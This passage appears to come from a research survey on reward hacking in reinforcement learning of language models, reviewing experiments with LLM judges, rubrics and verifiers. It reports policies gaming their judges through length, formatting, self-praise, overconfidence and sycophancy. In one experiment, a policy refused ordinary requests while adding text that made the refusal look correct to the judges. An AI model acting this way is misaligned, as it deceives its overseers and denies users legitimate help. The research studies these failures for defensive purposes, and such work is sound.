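A rubric breaks one large judgement into many small ones, which might leave a policy less room to exploit the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on medical and scientific questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses on the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

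Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end most of the policy's new credit came from the judge's mistakes. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

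The judges' error rates before training understated this difference. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B on responses from the untrained policy, and about seven times as many over the course of training. The two judges made similar mistakes, such as passing a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, or accepting a response that was on topic but never made the required claim.

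Results on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, were similar. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. In each case the share of incorrect credits started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had for the smallest policy. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger policies did not exploit the judge any sooner than smaller ones.

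They also found a possible signal for when to stop training. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The training reward kept rising almost to the end of every run, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop.

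In the most awkward result for this design, which concerns the stronger judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the responses more complete, which most of the rubric criteria required, but the judges without the rubric rated them lower on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. Mahmoud and colleagues show that their panel agrees with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, which is good reason to trust it on single criteria. That agreement does not establish which group of judges was right about overall quality, and adding another judge could not establish it either.

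*Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly uses a stronger judge from another model family to check the training judge's scores every 20 steps. Judges from different families are less likely to share faults, but the research on style shows that some faults are common to nearly all families.

### Longer responses

Length bias is the easiest fault to measure, because a program can count tokens. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models against reward models built from three preference datasets. To isolate the effect of length, they sorted responses from before and after training into 20-token bins by length and compared rewards within each bin. Length can explain very little of a gain within a bin, so they attributed the rest of the overall gain to the shift towards longer responses.

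| Dataset | Average tokens before and after | Share of reward gain due to length | Win rate over starting model | Win rate when length was the only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the policy was trained without the reward model and was rewarded only for getting close to a target length. On all three datasets, it did about as well as a policy trained the ordinary way.

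LLM annotators decided these win rates and may have a length bias of their own, but that bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained only on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Training for length evidently changed other features of the responses too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive writing. The results therefore don't show that 98% of the WebGPT gain was worthless.

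In the WebGPT results, a small bias toward longer responses also grew during training. The longer response won 55.7% of the human comparisons. Scores from the reward model trained on those comparisons had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt. Length then accounted for nearly all of the policy's gain from training on that reward model.

People seem to value length less than LLM judges do. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that when researchers corrected AlpacaEval for length, its agreement with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

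The problem persists with newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO training on a reward model doubled Qwen3-8B's average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests on which an LLM judge compares responses. A variant of GRPO that rescales the reward according to length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8. This gain was at least comparable to that of standard GRPO, so the extra tokens were not needed to achieve it.

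Simple length penalties have a mixed record. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted reward for long responses, training did not raise the reward at all on two of the three datasets. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average response from 94 to 72 tokens, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the normally trained one. The researchers also tried balancing the preference data so that longer responses no longer won more often. On Stack, this made the policy's responses shorter than the starting model's, and they won 57% of comparisons with those of the normally trained policy. On RLCD, it made the policy worse.

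A length penalty can also shorten responses while making the policy worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a recent reward model, with and without a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Hedging takes up tokens and reward models tend to favour confident answers, so the policy could easily improve both parts of the reward by hedging less.

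This is some of the firmest evidence of harm in the literature, because TriviaQA questions have known answers and the experiment used four random seeds for each setting. The harm came from the penalty, which was meant to correct the judge. Without it, 600 steps of training on the reward model left both confidence and factual accuracy unchanged.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction has removed a bias or led the policy to exploit a different one, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. Testers have to examine what the policy produces after optimization. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough information to rule out a shift to another bias.

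### Formatting, confidence and flattery

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured judges' formatting biases in *From Lists to Emojis* by removing a given feature from responses that contained it. This produced 200 pairs per feature that differed only in that feature. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the version with the feature won, for four of the judges they tested.

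| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90 | 76 | 87 | 87 | 89 |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 99 | 89 | 97 | 75 | 85 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 98 | 51 | 55 | 27 | 29 |
| FsfairX (8B) | 96 | 69 | 15 | 65 | 60 |

All four judges strongly favour bold text, so a second judge would probably not catch a policy that overuses it. A second judge might help with emojis and tone, because the judges disagree about them. People also tended to prefer responses with bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did, so some of this preference may be legitimate. People showed no such preference for emojis or links.

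It takes very little data to create a bias like this. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with bold text or lists from a preference dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining data chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added pairs favouring lists, amounting to 0.7% of the dataset, the figure rose to 77.5%. Adding the same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

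They then trained policies on these reward models and counted how often bold text and lists appeared. Both became more common, even with the reward model trained on the cleaned data. Methods that keep scoring the policy's latest responses, as PPO and GRPO do, amplified this bias more than DPO on a fixed batch did. One round of repeated DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as fixed-batch DPO did on 60,000. These counts don't depend on a judge's opinion. They show that the policy learns to produce the formatting that the reward model scores highly, but they don't measure whether readers are worse off.

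Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known flaw in the reward so that they did not have to measure true quality. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on an LLM judge's rubric scores and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected one chosen feature. The features were particular words, a rigid format, phrases of blessing, and the model's praise of its own answer. Controlling the bonus let them tell exactly when the policy began to exploit it.

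On instruction-following prompts, that happened at about step 116 for the favoured words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. The policy found a bias sooner if the feature was already more common in good responses. In the first 60 steps, responses with the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to succeed at the task, while self-praising responses had about half the odds of success.

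The policy never found the bias in two of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the behaviour was too rare in those domains, which fits Shang and colleagues' theorem about errors on very rare responses.

The self-praise run also shows that relying only on an evaluation by LLM judges can mislead researchers into choosing a policy that has learned to praise itself. On a test of instruction following, the self-praising policy scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the planted bias and 31.7 for the model before training. But on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the policy trained without the bias scored 8.5.

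Evidence on confident tone is less consistent. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favour responses that express high confidence, and that models trained with RLHF were overconfident on all five datasets. Lamparth and colleagues, using a newer reward model, saw no rise in confidence until they added the length penalty. Overconfidence therefore seems to depend on the reward model and on what else the reward includes.

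Flattery is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that several studies have found that some forms of sycophancy increase after training on preferences, but that it is often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible. The paper traces how people's comparisons can produce a biased reward, which can then make the policy more sycophantic.

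### A larger reward model after verified training

If weak reward models cause much of this exploitation, larger ones should reduce it. For its Nemotron-Cascade family of reasoning models, NVIDIA tested reward models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters with the same training recipe. On RewardBench, which measures how accurately reward models pick the better response in fixed pairs, the smallest scored 91.98% and the largest 95.15%.

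Training policies with the reward models produced larger differences. The developers scored each policy on Arena-Hard with and without style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting. The largest reward model gave the best result with style control. The policy trained with the smallest lost a substantial part of its score under this correction, and its responses kept getting longer during training. Response lengths were much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. The developers conclude that RewardBench is a useful guide, but that further improvement above a score of 90 is a poor predictor of how well a reward model will hold up in training.

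The runs with the smallest reward model also tended to collapse. In one comparison, the developers bounded the reward to limit the influence of extreme scores, and the best checkpoint before collapse then came at step 950 instead of step 550. The plain Arena-Hard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-controlled score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. The differences are small and the two runs used different rewards, but one would expect this pattern if the additional steps mostly improved style.

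The starting policy was AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which had already been through reinforcement learning on maths and code, so the experiment tested a judged stage that followed a verified one. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with checkable answers, ended about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest. Scores on code differed by less than 1%. Whether verified skills survive a later judged stage therefore seems to depend partly on the quality of the judge, at least in maths. Style control cannot remove every fault of Arena-Hard's judge, but AIME answers can be scored without a judge.

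### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

These problems also occur in full-scale training. DeepSeek reported reward hacking in R1's training, and MiniMax monitored its M1 model for length bias. The most public case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

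OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users never see most of the responses sampled during training, so the signal presumably requires a model that predicts their ratings, though OpenAI does not describe one. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

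The checks before release failed much as one would expect from the experiments. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the model had been trained partly on users' approval, so asking more users whether they approved was a poor way to find the fault. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

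This case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, published no comparison of runs with and without the new signal, and said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had also made the problem worse in some cases. It also did not say in what order it used its rewards. Still, its explanation suggests that one reward can limit the problems caused by another while both are in use. A policy trained in separate stages loses that protection once the limiting reward's stage ends, which is a reason to consider mixed training instead of either order.

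## Experiments on making judges more reliable

There would be less reason to leave judge-based rewards until last if judges were hard to exploit. Researchers have tried having judges reason before they score, training them on verdicts that a program can check, and replacing one overall score with comparisons on separate criteria. Each approach has produced better policies in some experiments, but in the most detailed study of reasoning judges, the highest-scoring policies were misleading the judges.

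### Judges that reason before scoring

A reasoning judge writes out an analysis of a response before scoring it, while an ordinary LLM judge gives the score straight away. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Gao and colleagues' design to compare the two in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model, as the gold judge to score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores.

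The ordinary judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned only to output a score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained with GRPO on a verifiable reward:

1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

A judge received a reward of 0.89 for giving a score of 6 when the gold judge gave 9, and −1 for giving no valid score. This second step mostly fixed formatting, since 5 to 10% of the judges' outputs had been malformed.

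Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. They scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts, using both the training judge and the gold judge.

With ordinary judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum score from the training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but policies exploited even the largest. A KL penalty did not prevent this exploitation at any of four strengths. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

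The table compares five of the judges. An agreement score of 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Ordinary, 14B, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Similar exploitation |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Similar exploitation |
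| Reasoning, 4B, imitating the gold judge first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitating the gold judge first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses poorly predicted the gold scores of policies trained with it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter ordinary judge did, yet its policies ended with much higher gold scores. Longer reasoning also helped. Policies exploited an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than one that wrote 200, and policies trained with either judge had lower gold scores, on average, than those trained with one that wrote about 980.

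### High scores for unhelpful responses

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the high gold scores came from misleading the judge. They looked most closely at a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. By step 1,100 it was refusing ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on personal habits, and adding text that made the refusal look correct to a judge. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 responses they inspected. The gold judge's instructions already told it to treat manipulative responses as very poor, and further changes to the instructions did not solve the problem.

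The same policy scored 89.6% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on those prompts, almost the same as o3, but it also relied on manipulation. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did not reach these levels.

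These scores are therefore almost no evidence of quality, since a user who asks for an essay and gets a refusal gains nothing. The small judges plausibly learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same responses misled both. But GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges, which suggests that the weakness is more widespread. A second judge revealed the exploitation in the experiments with ordinary judges, but here the second judge missed it, and the researchers discovered it only by reading the responses.

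The slow improvement before step 700 may have been genuine, but Liu and colleagues do not report when the manipulation began. If it began late, a short judged stage would have avoided it. Reasoning judges also require a lot of compute. In this experiment, running one took as many GPUs as training the policy.

### Training the judge on checkable verdicts

A judge can itself be trained on verifiable rewards before it rewards a policy. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues propose this method in *RLLM*, and it also forms part of *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). In their main experiment, the policy was Qwen3-1.7B and the judge was Qwen3-32B. They sampled 16 responses from the policy to each maths problem, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled each response correct or incorrect. They then trained the judge with GRPO on a balanced set of 18,774 examples, giving it a reward of 1 when its verdict matched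 the label and 0 otherwise. In the second stage, they used the judge's verdicts as the policy's reward.

The training recipe comes from *J1* (2025), which also covers judges that compare two responses. A stricter version of its reward is given only if the judge picks the better response in both presentation orders, so favouring a position does not increase the reward.

The judge's reward is verifiable because a program compares the judge's verdict with a label. But a larger model generated the labels and some of the reference answers. In one of the two problem collections used, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes, each reference is an answer that GPT-OSS-120B gave in at least five of eight attempts. The judge may therefore learn the larger model's mistakes.

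Whitehouse and colleagues trained the policies on two sets of 3,000 problems, one with answers that a rule-based program can check and one with answers it cannot reliably match. They tested the policies on five maths competitions with easily checked answers, so the results do not depend on another judge's scoring. The starting policy averaged 35.2% on these competitions.

| Reward for the policy | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
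|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, one score | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Rule-based check against a reference | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| Trained judge, no reference | 41.2% | 43.4% |
| Trained judge, with a reference | 40.9% | 43.2% |

The trained judge's advantage over the rule-based check is small on easy-to-check problems and large on the others. Much of this advantage comes from the checker's errors. In one example from *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a checker treated −4in and −4ni as different answers. A verifiable reward can thus be less useful than a good judge, at least when answers can be written in many equivalent forms.

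The judge's advantage over reward models may come partly from its size, since Skywork has only 8 billion parameters. But size does not fully explain the advantage, because with an untrained Qwen3-1.7B as its judge, the policy reached 38.8% on hard-to-check problems, better than with any of the three reward models tested. With an untrained Llama-3.1-8B as its judge, the policy did no better than with the best reward model.

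Training the 32-billion-parameter judge raised its accuracy on held-out verdicts from 70% to 81%, but raised the policy's average only from 41.9% to 43.4%. The policy did worse on one of the five competitions. Giving the trained judge a reference answer raised its accuracy to 92% without improving the policy further. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest this is partly because even an accurate judge cannot help when a group's responses are all right or all wrong.

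The 43.4% result came from a judge trained on the policy's own responses. The policy averaged 41.1% when the judge was trained on responses from Llama-3.1-8B instead, and 40.4% when it was trained on responses from Qwen3-8B, both slightly worse than with no judge training. This suggests that a developer who trains a policy on verifiable rewards first should train the judge afterwards, on the responses the policy now writes.

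A judge may also need to be more capable than the policy to benefit from this training. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained to judge its own responses, its accuracy stayed at about 57%, and the policy it rewarded did slightly worse than one rewarded by the untrained judge. If a stage with verifiable rewards makes the policy stronger, the next stage could therefore need a stronger judge.

The evidence on open-ended requests is weaker, because Whitehouse and colleagues used an untrained judge, Qwen3-1.7B, to compare pairs of responses from a policy of the same size. After training, the policy won 43.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, against 43.0% with the Skywork reward model and 37.5% before training. It also did better on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, but slightly worse on creative writing than a policy trained with another reward model. GPT-4.1 judged the Arena-Hard responses,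 as it did in the study where policies learned to mislead it. It is not yet known whether training a judge on checkable verdicts makes it more reliable on questions with no correct answer.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric makes a judge's standards explicit, so developers can inspect and edit them. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics include a category for pitfalls, or common mistakes. According to *EvoRS* (2026), rubric methods first used broad principles, then criteria for particular tasks or prompts, and some now generate or revise the criteria during training.

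Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, write new criteria for every comparison. Their judge first identifies how two responses differ, then follows a general guideline to choose weighted criteria that fit those differences. On each criterion it gives a verdict from −2 to 2, where a positive number favours the first response. A program then combines the verdicts:

sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

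If the first response is slightly better on accuracy, with a weight of 3, and much worse on tone, with a weight of 1, the result is (3 − 2) / 4, or 0.25 in its favour. During policy training, the system compares each response with one chosen at random from the group, which avoids comparing every pair. Programs also check requirements such as length and format, and a developer can use their results as part of the reward or as conditions that a response must pass. This combines both kinds of reward in a single stage, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether to train on those requirements before or after using the judge.

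Jia and colleagues report stable gains in policy training after replacing a reward model with this system. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small test of ordinary rubric rewards on 402 instruction-following prompts with expert-written criteria. The policy's average score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and its responses became a third shorter, so rubric rewards don't always make responses longer. But the policy's score on the training prompts began to fall after three passes through the data, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same validation prompts on which they reported results.

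Rubrics did not protect the ordinary judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why a generally accurate reward can still fail. It traces over-optimization to errors among the highest-quality responses, where a reward cannot reliably distinguish excellent from great. Untrained models rarely produce such responses, so a reward model has few examples to learn from, yet training pushes the policy towards producing them.

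### Adding criteria one at a time

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, proposed changing the target during training. Their judge is a frozen copy of the policy as it was before training, so the method needs no stronger model. It relies on judging being easier than writing, and they offer a simple way to measure this advantage. If the judge chooses between two responses, the expected gain in quality over a single response is

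average difference in quality × (probability of choosing the better one − 0.5)

when that probability is the same for every pair. If responses differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.04. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a small training update improves quality in proportion to this gain. The gain disappears if the policy's responses become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart, and turns negative if the judge comes to prefer worse responses.

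For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses and the judge compares every pair on one criterion. A response's reward for that criterion is its win rate against the other seven. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13 for creative writing. The newest always has half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. With three active criteria, suppose a response wins six of seven comparisons on the newest, and three and four of seven on the others. Its reward is

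(0.5 × 6/7) + (0.25 × 3/7) + (0.25 × 4/7) = 0.68

The 100-step interval came from a separate test in which policies trained on a single criterion for 200 steps. Their performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. This is further evidence that training on any one judged reward should be short.

The researchers compared their method with using the whole rubric from the start, and tested its two main features separately. All the policies in the table began as Qwen3-4B, and GPT-5.2 judged their stories. The first two columns give win rates against the starting model. The third gives scores on a writing benchmark, where the starting model scored 77.0.

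| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, one score per response | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Whole rubric, pairwise | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Criteria added gradually, scores | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

Most of the improvement on creative writing came from pairwise comparison. Gradually adding criteria brought a further 4 points on FictionBench and 1 on Creative Writing v3, but did worse on LechMazur. On FictionBench, giving the newest criterion half the weight made little difference compared with equal weights, which produced a win rate of 72.1%.

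The full method preserved more variety in the policy's outputs. Entropy ended at 93% of its starting value, compared with 73% when the policy trained on a single score from the whole rubric. A later stage should therefore have more varied outputs to learn from.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained policy's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence of real improvement than another LLM judge's score, especially given the results with reasoning judges. But the annotators did not compare the method with using the whole rubric at once, so the evidence that it works better than that approach still comes from LLM judges.

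The policy improved for most of its 1,300 training steps, but that does not mean a long judged stage is safe. Motwani and colleagues used an effective batch size of 8, compared with 1,024 for Liu and colleagues, so each of their steps involved far less training.

On HealthBench, adding criteria gradually mattered more than comparing responses in pairs. The full method raised the score by 14.6%. The gain fell to 8.3% when the judge used the whole rubric at once, but only to 13.4% when it still added criteria gradually and gave scores instead of comparisons. Rubrics written for each prompt gave a gain of 13.5%. Motwani and colleagues explain that medical criteria are easier to verify, so a judge can score them well without a comparison. But they built the 13 medical criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, which probably helped on this test.

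Changing the criteria seems to matter more than their order. The planned order moved from basics such as following the prompt to subtler qualities such as originality. Three random orders produced win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% on FictionBench, all at least as good as the planned order. On Creative Writing v3, they ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%, with two of the three below the planned order's 69.3%. These results are about the order of judged criteria, and the order of verified and judged stages may not follow the same pattern.

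### Conflict between strict and creative tasks

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained in stages for a different reason. Their model, Rubicon, is a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on about 5,000 prompts with a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics. When they trained on strict constraints and open-ended creative tasks together, overall performance often fell. They call this a "seesaw effect" and think the two kinds of task pull the policy in conflicting directions.

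Huang and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first concentrated on following instructions, with programmatic checks and fixed rubrics. The second added creative and social tasks, with reference answers and rubrics for individual prompts. This is close to a verified-first order, though the first stage already included judged rewards. They describe the schedule as a practical measure and do not claim it is definitive. They give no results for the reverse order, so their experience supports separating the tasks more than it supports either order.

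Rubicon's average score across seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. Its score on IFEval, which tests constraints that a program can check, fell slightly from 83.6 to 81.7, but its scores on the other two instruction-following tests rose. Its accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions rose by 4.1 and 0.8 points, even though the rubrics did not target maths. Adding judge-based training to an already capable model therefore did little harm to the skills that a program can check.

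The staged schedule also let the developers improve the judge between stages. In early runs, which covered only a few skills, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. Huang and colleagues examined responses with unusually high rewards, sorted the exploits into types and wrote a new rubric to penalise them in later stages. They report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but give no figures for its effect. A developer could use the same approach with either order of stages, if some judged training comes early enough to reveal the exploits.

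## Errors and exploits in verifiable rewards

Putting verifiable rewards first makes sense only if they are more reliable than the judge that follows. Many checker errors are accidental, such as rejecting a correct answer because the checker can't parse its format. But policies can also learn to exploit checkers, and long training on checked tasks may teach a policy to infer what its grader rewards.

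### How often checkers are wrong

A checker's error rate depends heavily on the form of the answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes that checking can be highly accurate for multiple-choice questions and for the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Algebraic answers are harder to check, because a checker may reject a correct answer written in an equivalent form. The paper cites work by Xu and colleagues in which reducing such rejections improved training on maths.

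Even a verifier that matches answers perfectly can wrongly accept a lucky guess. A policy that guesses blindly among four options is right 25% of the time. In a group of four blind guesses, there is a 68% chance that some pass and some fail, and GRPO then reinforces the lucky ones along with whatever reasoning accompanied them. With AIME answers, the chance that at least one of four blind guesses is right is 0.4%.

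Luck of this kind is mostly random error, because it rewards different reasoning each time. But if admitting ignorance earns nothing and guessing earns 0.25 on average, training also systematically favours guessing whenever the policy doesn't know the answer.

Checker errors also make progress harder to measure. *In Open RLVR Improvement Depends on the Instrument* points out that most open training software uses the same function to extract answers for the reward and to report accuracy. A policy that only learns the expected format then appears to have improved at maths. In the paper's small experiment, a single run of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the same training could look like a success or a failure depending on how the answers were extracted and scored.

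### Random errors in a coding experiment

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tested how much random error training can tolerate by changing some unit-test passes to failures and some failures to passes. It trained mainly Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, then scored the policies on 90 other problems with the true test results.

In most of their runs, they flipped every test result for a whole group of responses at once. Without errors, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.487 to 0.890. In an expanded set of experiments, with three to six runs for each error rate, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of 0.890 when they corrupted up to 20% of groups. It was 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are uncertain. At a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from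 a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

As in the earlier calculation, random errors weaken the average update. Flipping 20% of groups leaves 60% of its strength, flipping 40% leaves 20%, and flipping 50% leaves nothing. (Even then, the policy in this experiment could learn to present its code properly, because the researchers never flipped the penalty for a missing code block.)

Errors that affect only some responses in a group seem to do more harm, because they change which response looks best. The table shows Qwen3-8B's best scores when 10% of results were wrong.

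| What each error flips | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.900 |
| Every test for every response in the group | 0.891 |
| One test for every response in the group | 0.893 |
| Every test for one response | 0.864 |
| One test for one response | 0.854 |

GLM4-9B also did better with errors that affected the whole group. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Real checkers make both kinds of error. A faulty reference answer affects every response to its prompt, while an unfamiliar format affects only the responses that use it.

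The researchers redrew the errors each time a prompt came up, so nothing in a response predicted whether its result would be flipped. They state that the experiment does not represent a checker with persistent blind spots. The tolerance of 20 or 30% therefore doesn't apply to a checker that always accepts a certain trick, like the checkers Egashira and colleagues built.

They came closer to learnable errors when they had a language model read the code and predict the test results instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy finished at 0.869, about the same as with real tests and 30% random errors. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller judge's predicted passes were more often wrong.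 Each judge was used in only one run. Still, this is a rare direct comparison of the two kinds of reward on the same task, and it supports the view that a checker with many random errors can be safer than a weak judge.

This tolerance may have limits. Zhu and Kang, whom the paper cites, argue that noisy data damages this kind of training. Some models also improve for reasons largely unrelated to the reward. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.6 points on a maths benchmark when rewarded for correct answers, 21.2 when rewarded only for incorrect ones and 15.8 when rewarded at random. Other open models, including Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo 2 7B, did not show this effect.

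Clay and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to the combination of model and prompts. If a model already tends to answer a narrow set of maths questions correctly, random rewards mostly reinforce right answers. An improvement in the policy is therefore weak evidence that its reward was accurate. In the coding experiment, however, scores dropped sharply once 40% of groups had flipped results, so most of the gain there depended on correct rewards.

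### Accuracy as a guide to reliability

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a later paper by the same researchers and one additional colleague, studies errors made by real judges and injects none. The researchers trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on rubric rewards for medical, legal and financial questions, using judges chosen from 52 candidates. Three frontier models graded the trained policies and also provided the standard for measuring each judge's accuracy. The measure was F1, which is 1 at perfect agreement and falls with both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

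As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, a judge's accuracy only roughly predicted how well a policy trained with it would perform. On the hard HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 31B had an F1 of 0.83 and Gemma 4 26B had 0.76, but the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.34 after training with either. When Qwen3-8B judged its own responses, its F1 was also about 0.76, yet the policy ended up worse than before training. LFM2 24B, with an F1 of only 0.54, still improved the 8-billion-parameter policy slightly, though it left the 1.7-billion-parameter one well below its starting score. Error rates measured before training are therefore not enough to order stages by reliability.

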